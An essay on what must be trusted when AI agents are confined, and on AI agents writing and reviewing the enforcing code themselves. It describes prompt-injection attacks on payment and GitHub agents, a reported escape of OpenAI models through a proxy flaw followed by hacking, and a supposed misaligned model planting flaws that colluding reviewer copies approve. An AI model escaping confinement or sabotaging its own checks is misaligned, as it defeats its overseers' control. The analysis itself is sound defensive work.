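# The trusted computing base of agent confinement when AI systems write the infrastructure

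## What has to be trusted when an AI agent is confined?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the actions. The program repeatedly sends the model the conversation so far and a list of tools, carries out the tool call that the model returns (reading a file, sending an email, paying a bill), and adds the result to the conversation, until the model answers in text. Because results re-enter the conversation, text that a stranger wrote can steer the next action. For example, the model may follow an instruction hidden in an email. Security engineers call this prompt injection. Partly for this reason, organisations confine their agents, which means keeping each agent from affecting or passing information to anything over which it has no authority.

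Other software confines an AI agent, using hardware and settings that somebody chose. The trusted computing base (TCB) of a security policy is everything that must work correctly for the policy to hold. "Trusted" here means depended upon, so a component belongs to the TCB if its failure could break the policy, whether or not anyone has good reason to rely on it. The software part of the TCB is the enforcing code, which decides what an agent may reach and applies those decisions. AI agents increasingly write this code too. Most of the ideas behind the TCB date from the early 1970s.

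### The confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. The customer can already stop the program from opening other files, but it could still pass the customer's data to the program's owner. Unlike wrong answers, such a leak generally leaves the customer no evidence.

Some of the leaks on Lampson's list are obvious, such as writing to a file in the owner's directory or sending the owner's program a message. Others use parts of the system that nobody thinks of as storage. Suppose the system refuses to open a file that another program already has open. The service opens the file to signal a one and closes it to signal a zero, and the owner's program reads the bit by checking whether it can open the same file. With two more files serving as clocks, the service can send a steady stream of bits without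 writing anything. The service can also vary its load on the machine while another program measures the changes in speed. Lampson called this a covert channel, a path that nobody intended for carrying information.

The simplest way to confine a program is total isolation, which forbids it to call any other program. Lampson rejected this as impractical, since it would forbid even innocent-looking requests to the supervisor, which can also leak. (The supervisor is roughly today's kernel, the part of an operating system that runs with full hardware privilege.) His replacement rule lets a confined program call another program only if that program is also confined or the customer trusts it. Nothing confines the supervisor, so the customer has to trust it, which effectively makes it a trusted computing base. AI agents are in the same position, because an agent that makes no calls cannot reach its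 model, which usually runs on another machine.

Lampson's confinement problem covers only leaks. For agents it has to cover actions too, since an agent that pays a false invoice does harm without leaking anything.

### The reference monitor and the trusted computing base

A year earlier, a panel working for the US Air Force had arrived at the same component in a different way. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and the panel worried that a malicious user with legitimate access would write programs to take over the operating system. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), the panel's report, based its solution on a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a record of what is allowed. The record is easiest to picture as a table with a row for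 each user or program, a column for each thing it might reach, and the permitted operations in the cells.

Anderson set three requirements for the monitor. It must be tamper-proof, because checks that a program can alter are worthless. The system must always invoke it, and any program that runs without its checks becomes part of the security mechanism and has to meet the same standard. It must also be small enough to analyze and test completely, since otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) equates this last requirement with being "capable of being proved to be correct".

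The commercial systems of the day did not meet these requirements. GCOS III, which ran on a Honeywell mainframe, operated mostly in a privileged state that suspended the hardware's memory checks. The panel also judged that, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, it was far too large to analyse. Anderson also required that the tools that build the software, compilers and linkers, be free of hidden entrances or have their output checked independently.

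The US Defense Department's criteria for evaluating secure computers, known as the Orange Book, made the term "trusted computing base" (TCB) standard. They first appeared in 1983, according to Wikipedia's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*. The Orange Book defines the TCB as all the hardware, firmware and software protection mechanisms in a computer system that together enforce a security policy. This definition is deliberately wider than Anderson's monitor because many systems had no small security kernel, and for those the TCB might be the whole operating system. Under the definition, correct enforcement also depends on what administrators enter, such as a user's clearance, so a wrong setting can defeat a TCB whose code has no faults. The department cancelled the Orange Book in 2002, but the term stayed in use.

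### Capabilities and least authority

In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, collected eight principles for designing protection:

- Economy of mechanism: keep the design small and simple.
- Fail-safe defaults: refuse access unless someone has granted it.
- Complete mediation: check every access.
- Open design: do not rely on keeping the mechanism secret.
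- Separation of privilege: where feasible, require two keys for one lock.
- Least privilege: give each program only what its job needs.
- Least common mechanism: share as little machinery between users as possible.
- Psychological acceptability: make protection easy enough that people use it correctly.

They offered these as warnings, so that a design which breaks one deserves a closer look and may still turn out to be sound.

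A capability puts several of the principles to work at once. Saltzer and Schroeder define it as an "unforgeable ticket" whose holder may use the object it names. In current systems a capability points to one object and carries particular rights over it, such as reading or writing, and no program can forge one. In terms of Anderson's table, a capability system keeps each row with the program it concerns, while the more common access control list keeps each column with the object. The difference matters when one program works on behalf of another. Under access lists, as Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, explains, an attacker can trick a privileged service into using its own rights on the attacker's behalf, and all mainstream operating systems have this weakness. (The word "capability" never refers here to what an AI model is able to do.)

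In *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, Alhindi (2026) built a team of agents to handle a small firm's supplier payments. One agent reads the suppliers' emails, including their invoices, and its only tool is a read-only inbox. Suppose an invoice contains a hidden instruction to pay an attacker, the model follows it, and the agent's program tries to call the bank. On seL4, the small kernel beneath the agents, a program refers to a capability by its position in a table, which the kernel keeps in memory that no program can access. The agent has no capability for making payments, so the kernel finds the position empty and refuses the call. This blocks the payment without relying on a filter to recognise the email as an attack.

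This is called least privilege, or least authority, and many deployed agents lack it. Alhindi describes an attack on an agent that was reading a GitHub project's public issues. One issue contained instructions to copy data from private repositories into a public page. The agent did so, which was possible because its access token covered every repository.

Capabilities determine which functions an agent may call, but not whether a given call is wise. A capability to send money, for example, does not restrict who receives it. In the same team, one agent approves payments and another makes them, so neither can pay alone, but the approving agent can still approve a false invoice.

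Even the narrow guarantee depends on correct code. To refuse the email agent, the kernel had to find the table, look up the position, compare the rights and return an error. If one route into the kernel skips the look-up, or a memory error elsewhere lets a program write into the table, the agent can reach the bank even though the written policy hasn't changed. Alhindi cites a case from July 2026 in which OpenAI models escaped from a test environment. The environment correctly restricted them to one route to the outside, a program called the package proxy, but they got out through a flaw in the proxy's code.

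### The layers of an ordinary sandbox

Most agents do not run on a kernel like seL4. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*, a guide for developers who run the company's coding agent, covers isolation, credential management and network controls. Its options include containers, file restrictions and a proxy that checks requests, and the agent always runs inside the boundary. These arrangements, together with what lies beneath and around them, give a TCB of roughly seven layers.

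| Layer | What it does for the confinement | What an error in it would undo |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Keeps the kernel apart from ordinary programs, and programs apart from each other | Every software limit on the machine, including those of a faultless kernel |
| Host kernel | Decides which files, memory and connections each program reaches | The separation between the agent and everything else on the machine |
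| Container or virtual-machine layer | Gives the agent a restricted view of the machine, or a simulated machine of its own | The wall between the agent and the host, or between two agents |
| Network proxy | Lets through only permitted traffic | Limits on sending data out and on fetching code or instructions |
| Orchestrator | Starts agents, hands them authority and passes work between them | Least authority: an agent starts with too much, or acts with another agent's rights |
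| Policy file | States what each agent may reach | The intended limits, even while every other layer works correctly |
| Credential store | Holds the passwords and tokens for outside services | Limits on what the agent does elsewhere, with no need to break the sandbox |

Each layer of confinement depends on the layers below it. A container shares the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel can let an agent escape the container. A virtual machine runs its own kernel, and an attacker who breaks that kernel still has to get past the layer that simulates the machine. Hardware faults can defeat any kernel. Heiser mentions Rowhammer, in which a program corrupts memory by repeatedly accessing it. A 2026 blog post, *Smaller, Provable, and on Hardware You Own and Operate*, points out that classical guarantees assume the operator controls the layer below the boundary, but on rented cloud machines another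 company runs that layer.

Further up, the layers mostly block different ways out, so adding one does not always make up for a weakness in another. Even a perfect kernel will pass data to a proxy that then lets it out. A wrong setting can also break confinement without an attacker. OpenAI reports that an outside evaluator, Irregular, ran hacking exercises on its models and told them they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access anyway. Anthropic says it has spent most of its engineering effort on agent security on containment through sandboxes, virtual machines and controls on outgoing traffic, and that many of the most surprising failures have happened there.

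### The argument from size

The case for a smaller TCB is easiest to quantify for the host kernel. Heiser uses a software engineering rule of thumb of one to three bugs per thousand lines of code. Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines. At 20 million, a low reading of that phrase, the rule gives 20,000 to 60,000 bugs. A microkernel keeps only the few functions that need full hardware privilege and runs drivers, file systems and other services as ordinary programs. The seL4 microkernel has about 10,000 to 12,000 lines, and at 10,000 the same rule gives 10 to 30 bugs.

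The rule counts bugs of every kind, and most of them do not break isolation, so it does not show that the microkernel is two thousand times safer. A bug that garbles a log message or stalls a printer, for example, does not help an agent escape. Heiser also cites a public vulnerability list that shows about ten critical exploits a year for Linux, compared with tens of thousands of estimated bugs, though the list includes only vulnerabilities that someone has found and reported. The rule is also about twenty years old and averages over very different code, and a given machine runs only part of a large system. Code moved out of the kernel, such as a network driver, still belongs to the TCB of any policy that depends on it, although a fault there no longer compromises the whole machine.

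The remaining argument is more modest and seems sound. An attacker needs only one bug of the right kind, and any line that runs with full privilege might contain it. People can examine ten thousand lines to Anderson's standard, but not 20 million. Even a system of 300,000 instructions seemed too large to analyze in 1972.

Keeping the trusted computing base small is not enough to make it secure. Researchers have found critical vulnerabilities in systems built on commercial microkernels, including QNX and INTEGRITY, and even ten expected bugs are too many if one of them is in the capability check. Testing cannot prove that a system is secure either. As Anderson pointed out, if a "tiger team" hired to break into a system fails, the system's security is still unknown.

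### Specifications and machine-checked proofs

A proof can cover the cases that testing leaves out. It starts from a specification, a formal statement of what a program must do. For the capability check, the specification might include the requirement that whenever a program makes a call through an empty position in its table, the kernel returns an error and changes nothing else. A proof establishes this for every program, every position and every state the kernel can be in, by reasoning about the code mathematically. If the proof shows that the code does only what the whole specification allows, the code has functional correctness. Such proofs are long and tedious, and a human reader would miss errors in them, so they are written in a proof assistant, a program such as Isabelle, Rocq or Lean. The proof assistant contains a small proof checker that accepts or rejects every step by fixed rules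 of logic. Confidence in the resulting machine-checked proof does not depend on who or what wrote the steps.

The checker compares code with its specification but does not check whether the specification is what anyone wanted. Heiser notes that people's expectations of a system are informal, so no proof can show that a specification meets all of them, though a proof can show that it has particular properties, such as keeping two programs' data apart. Heiser also estimates that verification effort grows roughly with the square of the specification's size, which heavily favours small kernels. seL4 was the first kernel to have its implementation proved correct in this way.

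## How much of the enforcing code do AI agents write?

AI agents write most of the new code at Anthropic and Google, and about 90% of the code of at least one agent runtime. Their share of the enforcing code is less certain, because the companies' figures don't separate enforcing code, such as permission checks, from other code, such as settings menus. There is more direct evidence for some layers of the TCB.

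### The companies' figures

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code that engineers merged into its codebase in May 2026. Before Anthropic released a coding agent called Claude Code in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic counts the lines that reach production and that it can trace to Claude. The true share may be higher, since the tracing has gaps and people did not write all of the remaining lines. Anthropic's leaders have estimated 90% or more, but their figure includes scripts and experimental code.

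In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, claimed that a prediction that AI would write 90% of code had come true at the company. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* argued that it probably had not, and that offhand percentages from executives deserve little trust. The 2026 figure is easier to rely on because Anthropic explains what it counts.

Google put the AI-generated share of its new code at 75% in April 2026, up from 50% in autumn 2025 and 25% in October 2024, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*. *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that chief executive Sundar Pichai described this code as AI-generated and approved by engineers. His wording leaves open whether Google counts lines, characters or whole changes, and whether a line accepted from an autocomplete tool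 counts the same as a line in a file that an agent wrote alone.

For OpenAI the evidence is thinner. Fortune (2026) quotes a researcher there, who posts under the name Roon: "100%, I don't write code anymore". That describes one person's work. So does a remark in the same article by Anthropic's Boris Cherny, who shipped 22 pull requests in one day and 27 the day before, all of them written by Claude. (A pull request is a proposed change that others can review before it joins the shared code.)

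No one has measured the share of code that AI writes across the industry, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). The software company Sonar surveyed 1,149 people who write code or manage developers, and on average they estimated that AI "generated or significantly assisted" 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. That figure includes code that people wrote with AI help, so it is not comparable with Google's 75%.

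None of these figures separates enforcing code from other code. Enforcing code is probably a small part of any large company's software, so people could have written all of it even if AI wrote 80% of the total. AI may well write a smaller share of enforcing code than of other code. In an older report by The Information, Rahul Sonwalkar, who runs the start-up Julius AI, guessed that AI might be drafting 90% of the code that users see, but significantly less of the code that controls the infrastructure behind it. Models have improved a great deal since then.

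### How people review the code

Google says that engineers approve its AI-generated code, but approval can mean anything from a careful reading to a glance, and careful reading gets harder as the amount of code grows. At Anthropic, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and the company says that human review has become a bottleneck. Anthropic says in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* that its customers have the same problem and only skim many of their pull requests.

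Anthropic has a team of agents review nearly every pull request. The share of pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. The company also looked back at the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its chat service, and found that such a reviewer would have caught about a third of them. Anthropic's engineers had missed all of these bugs, so the reviewer improves on human review alone, but about two-thirds would have got past both.

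Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, describes a process that relies on people even less. Before anyone opens a pull request, Claude runs the tests, and a second agent reads the change with no memory of how the first one wrote it. More automated tests follow, then two more AI reviews, one of them for security, and any unresolved finding blocks the merge. A classifier rates the change's risk and decides whether zero, one or two people must approve it. Some parts of the code always need a person's approval. Anthropic's staff try the new version before other users do, and the team can quickly switch off or undo a change that causes trouble. For the code that confines agents, a procedure like this is an acceptance gate, which a change must pass before it is used.

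The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author. Between June and September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share the team had to undo fell by more than 40%. This is good evidence that a smaller share of changes break the product. It is weaker evidence about confinement, because a team undoes a change when somebody notices a problem, and a sandbox with a hole in it still works normally for its users. If the permission checks are among the parts that always need a person, changes to them get closer attention than the average change.

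Nobody on the team, including the reviewers, keeps a complete mental model of Claude Code, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), and one pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. Wang reports that daily changes to Anthropic's main code repository, which is separate from Claude Code's, rose from about 2,500 in May to more than 30,000 in September.

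In November 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Ship, a beta service that gives other organisations agents that review and fix code changes and can also approve them. *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* (Kobie, 2026) reports the company's warning that the service may "miss bugs, security vulnerabilities, or other issues".

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found that code review was a bottleneck outside the AI companies too. They analysed 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, at 718 firms that had adopted AI coding tools at different times. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. The agents' code may have been worse, or the changes may have been larger and harder to follow.

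### Evidence from particular layers

The evidence is clearest for the runtime. Claude Code is a runtime that carries out the model's tool calls and checks which ones need permission. Wang says that Claude writes about 90% of Claude Code's code. The product also includes desktop, web and mobile apps, so the permission checks can only be a small part of that code, and people could in principle have written all of the checks. That seems unlikely, because the process Wang describes varies the number of people who approve a change, not who writes it. So Claude has very probably written some of the code that limits what it can do on users' machines.

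Agents also work on the settings of live systems. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little more than some text about the problem. Claude tried one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging flag that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that the work would normally have taken two to three days. The flag was not part of a security policy, but an agent that can change a cluster's settings may also be able to loosen the ones that confine programs. This one example doesn't show how often agents write security policies themselves.

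The package proxy that failed to contain OpenAI's models in July 2026 was also part of the TCB. After escaping, the models hacked another company, Hugging Face, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment* (2026). The incident is a reason to care how organisations write and check their proxies, but it is not evidence that AI wrote this one.

Lower in the software stack, the Linux kernel project accepts patches that people write with AI tools. As of early 2026, its documentation on coding assistants makes the person who submits a patch responsible for it. That person must review all the generated code and sign the usual statement that the project may lawfully use it. An AI agent may not sign this statement. A separate tag on the patch names the model that helped, so AI-assisted patches can be counted if their submitters disclose the help.

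### Agents that build and repair kernels

*OSFOUNDRY* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, describes and tests a set of agents that can build an operating system or fix bugs in an existing one. It addresses the problem that a prompt rarely states every constraint kernel code has to respect. For example, one function may rely on another part of the kernel to hold a lock, and an agent that does not know this can write code that compiles and then fails.

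OSFoundry therefore writes the assumptions down first, in a document made up of a plan and a specification. The plan sets out the goals, the parts of the system that the agents may change, and the checks that determine when the work is finished. The specification states, for each module, what must be true before and after an operation, what the module needs from other modules and guarantees to them, and how it uses locks. Because the specification is in structured ordinary language, a proof checker cannot compare the code with it, whereas one can for seL4.

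Four agents share the document. The specification agent reads any existing code, questions the developer and then writes the document. The implementation agent writes the code, builds the system and boots it in an emulator to test it. The review agent then looks for mistakes, and the refinement agent revises the document based on the review and the developer's comments so that the implementation agent can try again. All of this happens inside a container, so an existing kernel confines the agents while they write new kernel code.

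The team used OSFoundry to rebuild xv6, a small teaching operating system, as SpecOS. The specification agent derived about 8,000 lines of specification from xv6's code, and a developer checked the specification. The implementation agent then wrote about 13,000 lines of C in 259 modules. This is slightly more code than seL4 has, but the SpecOS count includes ordinary programs as well as the kernel. SpecOS boots and passes all 70 of xv6's functional tests.

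This is a complete working system, but the agents did not have to invent it. The specification came from xv6, working code that has been public for many years and that the models had probably seen in training. Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 compare each module with the original. It judged all 259 modules equivalent in the versions written by two models, one of which was GPT-5.4 itself. This comparison would not catch any flaw that xv6 already had. The researchers do not claim a machine-checked proof, and they say the tests provide no assurance beyond the behaviour they cover.

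The agents then added a graphical interface and three performance improvements to SpecOS. One of the improvements directly affects the isolation between programs. When a program in xv6 starts a copy of itself, the kernel copies all of its memory. In the new version of SpecOS, the two programs share the memory, and the kernel copies a page only when one of them writes to it. This made a benchmark up to 4.41 times faster, but it also created a new way for isolation to fail, because a program could alter another's memory if the kernel failed to copy a shared page before a write. SpecOS still passed the 70 tests, but people wrote those tests for a system that did not share memory in this way.

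The team also tried OSFoundry on Linux, which matters more for today's sandboxes. They chose eleven bugs that kernel developers had fixed in the previous three months. All the fixes were newer than GPT-5.5, the model in the experiment, so it was less likely to have seen them. OSFoundry and Codex, OpenAI's general-purpose coding agent, each used GPT-5.5 to try to fix all eleven bugs without human help. OSFoundry succeeded on nine and Codex on five. The team judged each patch with a test for the bug where one existed, and otherwise had a language model compare the patch with the real fix.

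The ratio comes from four tasks that OSFoundry solved and Codex did not. If the two systems were equally good, four such differences would all favor the same system about one time in eight, so the experiment does not establish that OSFoundry is better. The absolute scores are more informative here because they show that agents using a model that is no longer the newest fixed most of a small set of real kernel bugs.

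Some of those bugs were in security code. In one task, the kernel has to keep an authorisation record in memory while a paused operation still needs it, even if another program revokes the authorisation. Codex's patch did not handle a second revocation, when the record is already gone. OSFoundry's first patch had the same bug, but its review agent found it and the next version fixed it.

On the two tasks that both systems failed, OSFoundry's mistake began in the specification. One task concerned NTFS, the Windows file system, whose records include a number that gives the position of a name. The only valid position is just after the record's header, but OSFoundry's specification allowed any position inside the record. The resulting patch stops the kernel from reading beyond the record, but a malformed disk can still make it read from the wrong place within the record. The other task was to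 let the kernel replace a table of network services while programs were using it. OSFoundry's specification allowed a set of locks that did not guarantee that the old table would stay in memory until every reader had finished with it.

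## Why does it matter who wrote the enforcing code?

If an organisation installs kernel repairs like OSFoundry's on the machines that run its agents, the confinement becomes circular, because the agents help to write the next version of the kernel that limits them.

### A limit that depends on the party it limits

Suppose version 1 of the enforcing code is sound and confines an agent that is writing version 2. Version 1 can stop the agent from opening the wrong files, calling the bank or installing anything itself, but not from writing a bad version 2, because writing version 2 is the agent's job. Once the organisation installs version 2, version 1 no longer protects anything, and version 2 may then confine the agent that writes version 3.

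The first version must therefore enforce the policy, and every accepted change must preserve that enforcement, as in a proof by induction. Whether changes preserve it depends on the acceptance gate. If each accepted change has a small probability *p* of breaking enforcement, and nobody repairs the breaks, enforcement survives *n* changes with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in a thousand, the chance that enforcement has failed reaches 50% after about 700 changes.

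The organisation decides which code to install, so it can avoid relying on a model to confine itself. But if agents running the same model make that decision, the organisation is still relying on the model to confine itself. Some changes to Claude Code already don't require a person's approval.

### Three routes to a weaker limit

The simplest route is an ordinary mistake in which the author overlooks a case, as Codex did in its patch for the kernel's authorisation records. Another competent reader has a fair chance of noticing the mistake.

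The author and reviewer can also make the same mistake because they are the same model or similar ones. Suppose a model writes code that relies on a certain lock to keep a table in memory, but the lock doesn't do that. A second copy reviewing the code makes the same error and approves it, and a third copy probably would too.

The remaining route is a flaw that the author introduces because it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues a goal its developers did not intend, or because text it read while working steered it. Ordinary mistakes can occur anywhere in the code, and many either break something visible or don't affect confinement. A flaw introduced for a purpose is more likely to weaken confinement and to be where reviewers tend not to look, so how well a reviewer catches ordinary mistakes is a poor guide to how well it catches these flaws. The reviewer may also be compromised, because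 a copy of a misaligned model may have the same goal, and a reviewer that reads the same files may be steered by the same text.

### What a second review adds

An example with made-up numbers shows how much depends on shared mistakes. Suppose agents propose 400 changes a month to an organisation's enforcing code, and 1% of them, or four a month, carry a flaw that breaks confinement. A reviewer that misses 20% of the flawed changes lets through 0.8 a month, or nearly ten a year.

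A second reviewer that also misses 20% of flaws reduces the number that get through from 0.8 to 0.16 a month if its misses are independent of the first reviewer's. If it misses exactly the same flaws, the number stays at 0.8.

| Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second also misses | Flaws let through per month | Per year | Chance of a month with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (independent) | 0.16 | 1.9 | 85% |
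| 60% | 0.48 | 5.8 | 62% |
| 100% (identical) | 0.80 | 9.6 | 45% |

Each reviewer catches 80% of flaws in every row, so testing them separately would not show whether the pair catches 96% or only 80%. An organisation has to measure the overlap by testing the second reviewer on flaws that the first has missed. Even a single reviewer's 20% miss rate is unfounded for flaws that an author has placed to avoid review.

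### How much AI reviewers miss

Current models miss very few bugs in short programs. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) gave six of the AI companies' smaller models a written requirement and a short Python or Java program, and asked whether the program met the requirement. The models accepted about 1% of the buggy programs. They wrongly rejected 3.7% of the correct ones when asked for a verdict alone, and 5.9% when they also had to explain the problem and propose a fix. At the higher rate, the organisation in the example would get about 23 false alarms a month alongside its four real flaws, and people who see mostly false alarms may stop reading the alarms closely.

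Farrag also followed up the models' rejections and found defects in 79 programs that had passed an audit of the benchmark's labels. One set of tests in the original release had never run because the code defined the checks without calling them. AI reviewers can also find old flaws in widely used software. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 previously unknown high-severity flaws in open-source libraries, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026).

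Reviewers do much worse when they have to find every error in a longer piece of work. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested them on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. In the best condition, a single review found about 40% of the errors. Some errors were omissions, such as a missing function, which are harder to see than a wrong line. The reviewers were models from early 2026 or before. The exact rates are uncertain because a program matched findings to planted errors by keywords and line numbers.

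A kernel change differs from both tests because its correctness often depends on locks and assumptions in distant code. The closest evidence is Anthropic's retrospective review of past incidents, which found that its AI reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs. People had missed every bug in that sample, so it was a hard one.

### How far the misses overlap

Song's experiment also allows a rough estimate of the number the example depends on, which is how often a second reviewer misses an error that the first one missed. One review by Claude Opus 4.6, in a new session with no memory of writing the piece, found 56 of the 150 errors. Adding another review by the same model brought the total to 64, so the second review missed 91% of the 94 errors that the first had missed. Adding a review by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 instead brought the total to 85, so GPT-5.4 missed 69% of those 94. It missed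 only 57% of all the errors, so even its misses overlapped with Claude's more than chance would predict.

A different model helped, but part of the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer. Claude's three runs varied widely, finding 56, 37 and 29 errors. Song found that the mixed pair's small lead over two reviews by GPT-5.4 was not statistically significant.

Other researchers have measured how often separately written programs fail on the same inputs. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities write the same missile-launch program separately. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They ran 48 agent-written versions on a million random inputs. Two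 or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent. Versions written in different programming languages or by different agent systems also failed together, and many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

Redundancy still helped when the researchers grouped the versions in threes and took the majority answer, cutting the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) measured the benefit of such voting across 224 programming problems and twelve models. Groups of three or five versions achieved a little over 40% of the improvement that independence would have given, and groups written by a single model achieved less than 30%. Although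 these results for voting programs do not transfer directly to reviewers, they too show that using different models helps but falls well short of independence.

Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped more among accurate models, and among models that shared a developer or underlying design. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that mistakes became more alike as models improved. An organisation may still be safer with two strong, similar models than with two weak, different ones, because stronger reviewers miss fewer flaws, but the second strong model adds less than you would expect from its score alone.

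### Models judging their own work

A model reviewing its own work can judge it too kindly, even though it shares the author's knowledge. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked models to fix real software issues and then rate their own patches. They scored how often the models rated a working patch above a failing one, where 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The score was 0.99 when the patch appeared in a fresh conversation, but 0.89 when the model rated it in the same response that produced it. Another test used insecure patches that the model had written because of text planted in the project. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the conversation presented it as the model's own earlier work.

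Telling a model that it had written the patch did not by itself cause this leniency, and giving it more time to reason did not reliably remove it. Starting a fresh conversation largely removed it, which supports the Claude Code team's use of a fresh agent for review. But a fresh conversation does not give the model knowledge it lacked, so the mistakes that writer and reviewer share remain.

There is also evidence that models prefer their own output regardless of the conversation. The research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that the models preferred their own output to better human work. At an acceptance gate, a reviewer with that preference might reject a person's sound repair in favour of a worse one from an agent. The tasks were mainly research and analysis, though, so the size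 of the effect for enforcing code is unknown.

Researchers disagree about how general this preference is. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that early tests confused bias with quality, since a strong model that prefers its own answers to a weak model's may be right. Epoch's finding avoids this problem because the human work was better. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues in which more capable models were no less biased. But Guey and Bougault's *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) tested four models on revising text to meet objectively checkable instructions and found little or no bias, so perhaps the author's identity matters most when the standard is vague.

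### Don't human insiders pose the same problem?

On one view, an organisation should examine the enforcing code and ignore its author, because the same code has the same effect whoever wrote it. Organisations have always let people maintain the systems that restrict them. For example, an administrator who is not allowed to read the payroll files can often edit the rule that forbids it. People make mistakes, and different people make the same ones, as Knight and Leveson showed. Some people are also dishonest or get tricked.

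The old precautions still apply, including separation of duties, which requires one party to write a change and another to approve it. A particular piece of code isn't worse because an AI wrote it, and an agent's careful patch may well be safer than a tired engineer's. Ron and colleagues' result resembles the result for people and gives no reason to think that agents overlap more than people do when both work from the same document.

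Ignoring the author is safe only if the check catches every flaw. Otherwise, the number of flaws that get through depends on how many the author produces, what kinds they are, and whether the reviewer is prone to the same ones. All three change when agents replace people.

Volume is the easiest to quantify. Suppose the organisation in the example made eight times as many changes, in line with the growth in each Anthropic engineer's output, at the same error rates. With one review per change, 6.4 flaws a month would get through instead of 0.8. To stay at 0.8, the reviewer would have to miss only 2.5% of flaws instead of 20%. Speed adds to the problem, because a flawed change may be in use, and other changes may rely on it, before anyone would normally have read it.

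People also read code less closely as its volume grows, so shared mistakes matter more. A second engineer reviewing a change usually has a different education and experience of different failures, while a second copy of a model has the same training. If one engineer misunderstands a lock, that affects the engineer's own changes, but a model's misunderstanding can affect every change by every copy. Forecasting provides a rough comparison. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of three older models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas the figure for people in a crowd is typically 0.1 to 0.3. Forecasting world events is very different from reviewing a kernel, so this shows only that models from different companies can be much more alike than different people are.

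Bad practice can also spread between copies through what they read. According to EconoTimes' *Harvard Job-Market Paper Finds AI Agents Copy Accepted Cheating Solutions at 94%*, Sumer Vaid found that 94% of coding agents copied a cheating solution after seeing that one had been accepted. People also copy accepted code, but one person reads far less of it than thousands of agents do.

Uniformity also has an advantage. An organisation that discovers a model's blind spot can search all of the model's past changes for it and rerun the model on the same task to see how often the mistake recurs, which it cannot do with an engineer.

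### Checks that do not depend on the author

The objection is therefore strongest for checks that leave the least room for judgement. A test's result does not depend on who wrote the code, but it applies only to the cases tested. Ron and colleagues accepted only versions that passed 200 random tests, and those versions still failed on an average of 387 inputs in a million. A version with that failure rate has about a 93% chance of passing 200 such tests. Even a rare failure matters for confinement, because an agent may reach the failing case repeatedly or seek it out.

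A machine-checked proof covers every case that its specification describes. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) argues that a user with such a proof needs to trust only the specification and the proof checker, not the model. The checker does not rely on the model's assumptions about locks, and persuasive text in the project does not affect its result. The researcher who wrote the paper had an AI agent write a 7,800-line proof about a compiler in four days. An engineering post about the Monad blockchain, *finding bugs that frontier models miss*, describes a proof about the code that exposed an error an ordinary review by Claude had missed.

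Such a proof rules out any flaw that violates the properties in the specification, whether the author overlooked it, the author and every reviewer had the same blind spot, or the author put it there on purpose. This holds only if the author cannot alter the specification, the checker or the compiler. A compiler can add a flaw that appears nowhere in the source code, as Ken Thompson pointed out in 1984. The proof must also be about the code that runs. The Monad post warns that an implementation can diverge from a model that engineers have proved correct.

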